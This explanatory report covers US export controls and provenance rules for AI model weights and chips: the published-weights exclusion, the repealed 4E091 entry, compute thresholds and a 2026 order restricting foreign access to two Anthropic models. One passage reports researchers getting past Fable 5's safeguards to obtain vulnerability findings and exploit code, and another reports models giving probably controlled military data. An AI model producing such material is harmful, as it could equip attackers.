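# Model provenance rules and export controls on AI models and chips, and what they mean for open-weight releases

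## What counts as exporting, publishing and tracing an AI model

Export controls are laws under which a government decides which goods, software and technical information may leave the country and who may receive them. Provenance rules are a newer and looser group of rules that require companies to keep or disclose a record of where a product came from. Governments now apply both to artificial intelligence. In the United States, the main agency responsible is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. It has tightened limits on advanced AI chips since October 2022 and tried to restrict some AI models in January 2025, according to a law firm's history of the controls, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials wrote most of the underlying law for machines, blueprints and ordinary computer programs. Many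 disputes over AI export rules arise because a trained model is not quite any of these.

### Weights, open and closed

A trained model is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, often billions of them, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware, and knows how the numbers fit together (the architecture), can run or alter the model without the developer's help or permission.

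A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, while anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open-source model also comes with its training code and training data, so an outsider with enough money could in principle rebuild it. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, places open-weight models between the other two and writes that their developers withhold source code, training data and architecture. The claim about architecture can't be right in general, because nobody can run weights without knowing the architecture. Developers normally publish it, along with a small program for running the model, and withhold the data and the training code. The difference between open-weight and open-source rarely matters for export law, but it matters a good deal for tracing a model, because without the data an outsider has little beyond the developer's word for what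 the model was trained on.

People who download weights often change them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts or Korean conversation. Quantization rounds the weights so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Both produce a derivative model, which has different weights but keeps most of the original's abilities. In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an old one and never needs the old one's weights.

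Most people use AI through hosted access. They type into a website, or their software sends a request through a programming interface, and a model on someone else's servers answers. The user receives outputs but not the weights. Any company with the hardware can offer hosted access to an open-weight model, so the host and the developer may be different firms in different countries.

### How American export law works

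As Cremean explains, in the United States the State Department controls arms, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military, terrorist or police uses. Commerce gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

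The first question in applying the EAR is whether the regulations cover the item at all. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that defines this, covers everything inside the United States and everything of American origin wherever it now is. It also covers some foreign-made goods, either because they contain enough controlled American content or because their makers used certain American technology or equipment. Lawyers call all these items "subject to the EAR", but BIS states that this status does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence.

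Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS classifies items using its Commerce Control List, on which every entry has a control number. In 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. A D in that position would mean software, and an E would mean technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported to most places without a licence. The list had an entry for the weights of certain closed models, 4E091, from January 2025 until BIS deleted it on 19 November 2026.

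BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5, the most important for AI, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster note that for export purposes China includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so BIS usually names it separately. Many AI rules also cover companies located elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country.

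The term "export" covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", including by email or file transfer. Sending the item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Any of the three can require a licence.

An export can happen without anything crossing a border. Under the definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Release includes letting the person inspect the item or discussing it with them, so a conversation in California with an Indian citizen can be an export to India. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule does not apply to American citizens, green card holders, refugees or people with asylum.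 It applies to everyone else, from tourists to researchers on work visas, many of whom work at AI laboratories.

The definition of a deemed export covers technology and source code "but not object code", the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. It is not obvious where weights belong. They resemble object code in that a machine runs them and a person can't usefully read them, but BIS filed them under E, technology, in its 2025 control list entry, 4E091. That entry is now gone, so the list no longer offers an answer. Giving a visiting foreign engineer a copy of the weights in San Francisco is a deemed export if weights are technology, but not if they are more like object code. The statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item, and law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*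 (2026) notes that Commerce has not identified the item for which an AI model would be necessary.

A company can send or store unclassified files, including model weights, abroad without exporting them if it protects them with end-to-end encryption of an approved standard, nobody gives a third party the means to decrypt them, and the company does not deliberately store them in a D:5 country. Anyone who hands over a password or key knowing that it will release a controlled file needs the same authorization as for handing over the file itself.

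### The published exclusion

A developer who puts weights on the open internet relies on a short provision with a large effect. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the regulation as of 13 August 2026, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The provision gives five examples of how this can happen:

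- subscriptions open to any individual who wants one
- libraries and other collections open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can attend
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a public website
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work to co-authors, editors, fundamental researchers or conference organisers, with the intention that it will become public if accepted

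The exclusion has no threshold of size, capability or danger. It covers both technology and software, so the question of how to classify weights largely doesn't matter for a public upload. It also removes the item from the regulations altogether, whereas a licence exception would only excuse one transaction, so controls based on the destination or the recipient no longer apply. Some duties remain because they apply to people. For example, an American who knowingly helps a foreign chemical weapons programme needs a licence for that help even if every file involved is public.

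Many open-weight releases come with licence terms, and some terms can conflict with the condition about "further dissemination". A term that forbids passing the file on conflicts with it, and a scheme in which the developer vets each applicant before granting a download probably would too. A term that forbids military use doesn't obviously conflict, because it limits what a downloader may do with the file.

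BIS has made two exceptions to the rule that published software and technology are not subject to the EAR. The first covers encryption software under control number 5D002, which stays subject to the EAR after publication unless it is publicly available object code whose matching source code meets extra conditions in the encryption rules. For this software, making a file available for download from abroad counts as an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorized transfer. Encryption source code is outside the regulations when printed in a book, but not when stored on a disk. The second exception covers files ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver. BIS has made no such exception for model weights, but these two show that it can write one for a particular kind of digital file.

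Under a neighbouring provision, technology or software arising from fundamental research is outside the EAR even before it is published, if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. This exclusion ends when they or their employer decide to keep the results proprietary. A closed model's weights are therefore subject to the EAR, even if the science behind them appeared in a journal.

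### One set of weights, three acts

Suppose an American company has trained a model, kept the weights private, and now wants people abroad to use it. It could give them access in three ways, and the traditional rules treat each differently.

If a developer posts a model's weights on a public website and lets anyone copy and share them, the weights are published and fall outside the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A laboratory in Beijing may then download them and send copies to anyone else without a licence.

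The company could send the same file privately to a partner firm in Germany. That is an export of an item subject to the EAR. Since no control number now names model weights, the file would most likely be EAR99, and an ordinary German company could receive it without a licence. The sender may need a licence, however, if the partner is on the Entity List (the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence), or if BIS has sent the sender an is-informed letter, which tells it that specified exports need one. If the German firm forwards the file to Brazil, that is a reexport and must be assessed separately. If the partner is a co-author and the two mean to publish the weights, the fifth example in the exclusion may cover the transfer.

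The company could instead keep the weights on servers in Virginia and sell hosted access. The traditional view of this arrangement rests on letters BIS wrote to companies that asked for advice. BIS (2009) advised that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore had no general duty to ask about customers' nationality. The letter left in place the limits on knowingly assisting missile, chemical and biological weapons work, and defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to the case of a hosted model. A foreign user ran a program on an American server, sending in data and receiving processed data back, and BIS found no export of software. It added that there "may be export of technology in this context", without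 saying when.

Companies relied on these letters for years, but the letters are narrow in scope. BIS limited its 2009 advice to the facts before it, and neither letter addresses a service that could write a working cyberattack on request. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position on two of Anthropic's models, treating access itself as requiring a licence.

Under the traditional scheme, the EAR has the least control over public uploads, even though an upload permanently gives every foreign government the complete model. A private transfer gives the same file to one firm, yet the US government has several ways to intervene. This imbalance is not just an oversight by the drafters, because a licence is a decision about a particular recipient, which a publication doesn't have.

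### Maker, ingredients and location

Export law depends on what is being transferred and to whom, while provenance rules require facts about the model's past. People arguing about provenance rules often conflate three separate claims.

| Claim | What would help to establish it | Rules that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the model | Company records, ownership, the original release | Bans and purchasing limits aimed at developers from a particular country |
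| What it was built from | Records of earlier models and training data; technical comparison of models | Disclosure duties, AI bills of materials, measures against distillation |
| Where it is running | Data-centre records, checks on chips | Chip licences, limits on rented computing, rules on where user data may go |

Suppose a firm in California downloads a model whose weights a Chinese company has published, fine-tunes it on medical records and runs the result in Ohio. Whether a lawyer would call the result a Chinese model depends on whether the claim at issue concerns who made it, what it was built from or where it runs. Its maker is American, but most of what it was built from is Chinese. It runs in the United States and sends nothing back to China unless someone has set it up to do so. Running the model in Ohio largely addresses worries about foreign access to patients' records, but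 not the worry that the original developer trained in some hidden behaviour. A ban that covered only models "developed by" Chinese companies might miss the derivative, because an American firm made it.

The newest American chip rule depends on location and on a fourth fact, the customer's identity. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the test is whether an overseas data centre supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Which model the chips are running and who built it don't matter, except that commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, are exempt.

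Under an older rule in export law, a foreign product that incorporates controlled American software is generally not subject to the EAR if the American part makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for the most heavily restricted destinations. This calculation works for a machine with American components but suits a fine-tuned model badly, because the earlier model's contribution is spread across all the weights and has no separate price.

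A regulator also has to decide what to accept as evidence for any of these claims. Provenance is the record of who made the model, from what, and with what changes, while an attestation is a signed statement that some fact holds. For example, under the EAR, a supplier of ordinary goods may sign a certificate stating that its product would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain destinations or users, and the buyer can keep this on file. The certificate is optional, and the supplier who signs it may be mistaken or lying. BIS warns that it does not regard the certificate as the only step in a company's checks.

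Some chips hold a secret key that the manufacturer installed, and use it to sign a digital fingerprint of the software loaded on them. Someone far away can check the signature and learn, with fair confidence, that a particular file is running on a genuine chip. If the fingerprint matches that of a published model, the checker has identified the weights exactly. But changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a slightly fine-tuned model no longer matches, and the signature can't be used to tell which model it came from.

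## Export licences for model weights, and the exclusion for published weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a short-lived control list entry for model weights, 4E091. The Biden administration brought the rule into force on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Most of the rule concerned chips. 4E091 covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and excluded open-weight models. BIS never enforced the entry. Its details still matter because anyone drafting a new control on weights will have to decide how to measure a model and what to do once a similar one is public.

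### What needed a licence

BIS chose to control weights because they are the part of a model that an adversary can't easily produce. Architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, but training the weights of a leading model took thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who obtains the weights doesn't need to do that training, and can remove the model's safeguards more easily than a user of the hosted version could. BIS regarded even one leak as extremely serious because the weights could then spread anywhere.

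An exporter needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, including allies. A licence exception applied to companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They could receive weights without a licence anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines. Other recipients faced a presumption of denial. For example, an American laboratory could have kept its best model in its own secure data centre in Warsaw, but it would have needed a licence to send the weights to a Polish company, and BIS expected to refuse such licences.

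BIS's explanation of the rule is inconsistent on this point. BIS says in one passage that every application will face a presumption of denial, and in another that applications for the favoured places will face a presumption of approval. The regulation itself sets a presumption of denial only for recipients headquartered outside those places.

BIS also waived the deemed export rule for permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the favoured places. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a San Francisco laboratory could have worked with the weights without a licence. BIS did not mention visitors or short-term contractors in the waiver.

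The control also covered some weights that no American had trained. If a French company trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too, and remained so even if they were later fine-tuned on other hardware. BIS reasoned that nobody could train on this scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. It also warned US cloud companies about training such a model for the American subsidiary of a firm based outside the favoured places. There was a substantial risk that the subsidiary would send the finished weights to its parent, and the cloud company might then have aided a violation by handing them over.

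The rule added no restrictions on hosted access. BIS wanted foreign customers to keep using even the most advanced models through applications and APIs while the weights stayed in a secure location.

### Counting to 10^26

The technical notes to 4E091 show how to count operations, using a model with a single layer. Suppose the layer has N weights. To process one piece of training data, the computer multiplies a number by each weight and adds up the results, which takes 2N operations. It then works backwards to find out how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, 4N operations, because the computer has to calculate the effect of the inputs as well as that of the weights. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and D pieces cost

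C = 6ND

where C is the training compute. For a language model, D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights that the model uses for each token.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

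C = 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. With the same number of active parameters, Moonshot would have needed to train on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

The choice of N makes a large difference for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights in total but uses only a small share of them for each token. N should be the number of active weights, because the rule counted arithmetic that the computer performed, and idle weights need almost none. Using the total instead would give about 9 × 10^25 operations, just short of the threshold.

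The formula gives only an estimate, because it leaves out some of the arithmetic inside a language model and any training after the main run, such as fine-tuning, which counted under the rule. It works well enough for Kimi K2, since the omitted computation would have to be more than 30 times that of the main run to put the model over the threshold.

BIS also tried to stop developers from avoiding the threshold through distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent on training it. For example, if a company used 5 × 10^24 operations to train a small model, mostly on unpublished answers from a closed model that had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the small model would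 count as having used more than 2 × 10^26. But the provision covered only data that was "not published", so a developer could have left the larger model out of the total by publishing the answers.

### Open models and their derivatives

The first note to 4E091 excluded published weights, using the definition that already applied across the EAR. The EAR's general exclusion for published material already covered these weights, so the note did not change their status.

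The note introduced a rule for derivatives, where a company downloads an open-weight model, trains it further and keeps the result private. The result is a closed model, but most of the work behind it is public. BIS excluded it unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. BIS's explanation gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the binding figure is the regulation's 2.5 × 10^25. The reference amount is unclear because the text refers to the operations "defined in Note 2", and the entry has two notes with that number. One defines training operations in general, and the other describes the compute needed to match the best open-weight model. The second reading seems more natural, because the allowance would then grow as open models grew.

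In early 2025 the allowance had little practical effect. A developer could have trained Kimi K2 for another 2.5 × 10^25 operations, about eight times its original training, and the total would still have been below 10^26. The allowance would have mattered only for open-weight models whose original training used at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, used about half that.

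In its explanation, BIS described a further exclusion for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The regulation set a different test, based on compute. The threshold was the number of operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by a range of common benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt from the control. To give exporters certainty, BIS added that the threshold should not fall as methods improved. Exporters could apply the test themselves, relying on any available government guidance or technical opinions, or ask BIS for a ruling.

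The two versions can give opposite answers. Suppose Kimi K2 were the best open-weight model. Moonshot had shown that about 3 × 10^24 operations were enough to train it, so the exclusion as drafted would have exempted only closed models that were already far below the threshold. An inefficiently trained closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and performed worse than Kimi K2 would have stayed under control, although nobody would have had a reason to steal it. The exclusion would have had an effect only once matching the best open model took more than 10^26 operations.

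The table applies the entry to some invented cases. It assumes that matching the best open model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

| Model | Operations counted | Licence needed under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Published, any size | Any number | No |
| Closed, trained from scratch | 1.1 × 10^26 | No, because matching the best open model takes more |
| Closed, trained from scratch | 2 × 10^26 | Yes, unless the licence exception applies |
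| Closed, made from an open model of 1.2 × 10^26 with 10^25 more | 1.3 × 10^26 | No, because the additional training is within the allowance |
| Closed, made from the same open model with 5 × 10^25 more | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes, unless the licence exception applies |

### Why BIS left open weights out

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, had already studied open weights on President Biden's orders. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

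BIS cited this report and added its own reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and closed developers kept their better methods secret. It also thought that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models for themselves.

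Some of these reasons could stop applying. An open-weight developer may train a model with more than 10^26 operations or catch up with the closed laboratories, and BIS promised to keep watching for heightened risks. Researchers and small companies would still benefit from open models that had caught up, but a more dangerous model would need larger benefits to outweigh its risks.

### Whether the exemption defeats the control

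Under the exemption, a company that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one Polish customer could lawfully have posted them for the whole world, including the Chinese military. That seems self-defeating if the rule's aim is to keep dangerous abilities from adversaries.

BIS's reply concerns closed models that are no more capable than an open-weight model already available. An adversary has no incentive to steal such a model, and a licence requirement only burdens its developer. This is a good argument for lifting controls on closed models as open ones catch up. It doesn't justify letting a developer publish a model that is better than anything already public, because adversaries would have no open-weight equivalent until the developer published it.

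For that case, BIS was relying on its prediction that companies would not publish their best models. This was commercially reasonable, since a laboratory that spends heavily on a leading model usually wants to charge for it. But it made the control's effect depend on the choices of developers, some of them outside the United States. An American ban on publishing would not have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi K2, which was also trained with far too little compute to fall under 4E091.

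The control cannot stop a capability from spreading once anyone publishes an equally capable model, but it can delay the spread for as long as the closed model is ahead. Delay was part of BIS's stated aim. It wanted advanced models to spread in stages, so that people could understand the risks of each generation and prepare defences before the weights were widely available. The exemption for published weights is compatible with that aim, but it limits the delay to the lead that closed models have over open ones, so if open models are a few months behind, the control delays the spread by only a few months.

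### Training compute as a measure of danger

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Compute has advantages for regulators because developers decide how much to use before training, so they know in advance whether a rule will apply, and inspectors can check the figure against records without testing the model. The European Union also uses a compute threshold, of 10^25 operations, to identify general-purpose models that need closer oversight.

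BIS's evidence supported a narrower claim, that more compute tends to improve performance when the architecture stays the same. But developers keep changing their architectures, data and training methods, and BIS acknowledged that closed developers' private methods let them get more capable models from the same compute. Two models trained with the same number of operations can therefore differ substantially in capability.

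A fixed threshold also goes out of date. BIS expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make activities that threaten national security much easier, but as methods improve, models with the same abilities need less compute to train and fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but also a growing number of ordinary models, and BIS would have to keep lowering it.

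4E091 also set the same threshold for every kind of model, although BIS warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had used a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for reporting on models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A training-compute threshold doesn't account for improvements after training, when a user can often get better results from the same weights by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies together.

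Compute could still serve as a first filter for choosing which models the government should test. 4E091 instead used compute to decide whether an export needed a licence, and a model's capabilities mattered only in the comparison with open models.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department also promised to rescind and replace the rule.

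The new administration was more favourable to exporting models, especially open ones. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American hardware, models and software to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier. The plan also argued that open-source and open-weight models had strategic value because they could become global standards. It left developers to choose between open and closed release but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The plan stated policy and did not change the EAR.

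The formal repeal took much longer, and 4E091 remained in the Code of Federal Regulations in the meantime. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and allows Congress to vote to reject it. The Commerce Department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, rejected that argument. GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not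 yet final, but found that a blanket promise not to enforce changed companies' rights and obligations in practice. The promise was therefore a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

The department's announcement had not repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Pillsbury therefore advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule, since it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. Pillsbury also pointed to General Prohibition 10, the part of the EAR that forbids dealing in an item one knows was exported illegally. The practical risk was probably small, because a company could cite the announcement in its defence.

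BIS formally rescinded the rule and removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, ending the uncertainty about future exports. It kept a few of the chip provisions, according to Morrison Foerster. Without the 4E091 entry, the special rule for weights trained abroad no longer applies to anything. The repeal is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. A repeal does not ordinarily legalise earlier conduct, so an unlicensed export of covered weights in the summer of 2025 is still a violation in theory. However, BIS has stated that it never enforced the rule, which would make a prosecution hard to defend.

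### The European Union and the Wassenaar Arrangement

4E091 was an American measure with no international counterpart. The main international list of dual-use items comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on what to control and then apply the list through their own laws. When BIS wrote the rule, neither that list nor the European Union's, which draws heavily on it, had an entry for AI model weights. The EU's 2025 update added items such as quantum computers and advanced chips, but no general entry for weights.

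A particular model might still fall under an existing entry. For example, both lists cover software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", and a government could argue that this includes a model built for that purpose. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking would be much harder to fit into the entry, because it was not specially designed for that use. EU governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows it is for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

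Both systems generally exempt software and technology in the public domain, which they define much as the EAR defines published material. So if Wassenaar's members added closed weights to their control list, open weights would stay uncontrolled unless the members also changed that exemption.

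## The June 2026 order that treated access to a hosted model as an export

By June 2026 the Commerce Department had promised not to enforce 4E091, its control list entry for closed weights, and the rule behind it had never restricted hosted access. So the department used a private letter to Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, to cut off foreign users from two of its models. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even through a website. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

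### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

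Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that were already known.

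Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and one of these was Kimi K2.7, a successor to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from other models.

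Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and Bloomberg obtained a copy (its report is in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

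The order covered a bank in London, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own engineers on work visas, but not American citizens or green card holders. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter two weeks later, on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

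The second letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, so for four days selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5. This arrangement makes some sense because the government knew who the Mythos 5 users were, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 had never been on general release, and Anthropic kept it restricted to approved partners. The company was still working with the government to add more partners, including foreign ones, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

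Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government testing. Lutnick had mentioned a commitment to work on standards for releases in his second letter, but without giving details, so it is hard to tell how much of this was a condition for lifting the order.

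### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, deals with "emerging and foundational technologies", and Congress wrote it for new technologies that the control lists did not yet cover. It depends on an earlier step in subsection (a), reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. That subsection requires the President to run a regular process, with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, to identify technologies that are essential to national security. Those running it must consider how controls would affect development in the United States and whether they would limit the technology's spread abroad, and allow a period for public comment.

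Under subsection (b)(1), Commerce then controls the technologies identified in this way. The official text at GovInfo allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes Lutnick's letter well. But it is unclear whether anyone had first identified the technology in the required way. Four House members from both parties asked about this in an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need one.

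Kessler's answer may be right about is-informed letters in general, because BIS can send them under several parts of the EAR. It is less convincing for section 4817, where the interim power covers only technologies that the interagency process has identified. The first ground looks weak unless the government had already identified models like these.

The second ground, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence service in certain countries will end up using it. PocketLaw's *Section 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists these countries as Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with two groups of heavily restricted countries that include Iran and Cuba. Commerce usually aims its is-informed letters at trade with particular buyers.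 According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, many have covered chips and chipmaking equipment bound for Chinese companies with possible links to weapons programmes.

It is hard to see why a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence should require a licence for ordinary users in countries such as Portugal. The best reply is that Anthropic could not tell who its users were, so a control limited to accounts in China would miss a Chinese intelligence officer who opened one from Lisbon. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, though they call the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. But the order could also miss an officer who borrowed an American's account, because it left Americans free to use both models.

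The licensing procedure doesn't suit a consumer product either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's instructions for § 744.22 require an applicant to include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and Anthropic would have had nothing to report for nearly all of Fable 5's customers.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the case for acting anyway. Export controls have long covered intangible technology. If officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but it doesn't show that Commerce had the power to treat access as an export.

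### Whether using a model exports it

Both grounds require an export, a reexport or a transfer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the running model.

The weights are the easiest case, because a closed model's weights are subject to the EAR and someone could send them abroad. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would have affected only people with access to the files, such as some of Anthropic's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein points out that these might be the people needed to fix the safeguards. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further, claiming that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the engineers at American laboratories, since up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born.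 That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

A stronger argument for the government is that each answer is an export. The EAR defines technology by its content, so instructions for making a controlled item count whether an engineer or a model wrote them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of this idea by the Law Reform Institute. With help from an expert on arms export rules, the institute asked models from four American developers plain questions, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category of weapon or equipment. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so the test shows that models can produce material of the controlled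 kind, but not that the material would work.

The article treats the company that runs the model as the exporter, since it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model. The exclusion for published information might not protect the company either, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something that nobody has published, and an answer to one person is not a publication.

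This theory could justify requiring a licence for particular answers, such as working attack code, if the EAR controls them. It can't easily justify the June order, which covered the two models as a whole. Most people use chatbots for things like cover letters and spreadsheets, and those answers contain nothing that the EAR controls.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests whether access itself meets the definition of release, the act that makes a deemed export. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, so merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and theoretical or potential access is not a release. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question learns nothing about its weights, architecture or source code.

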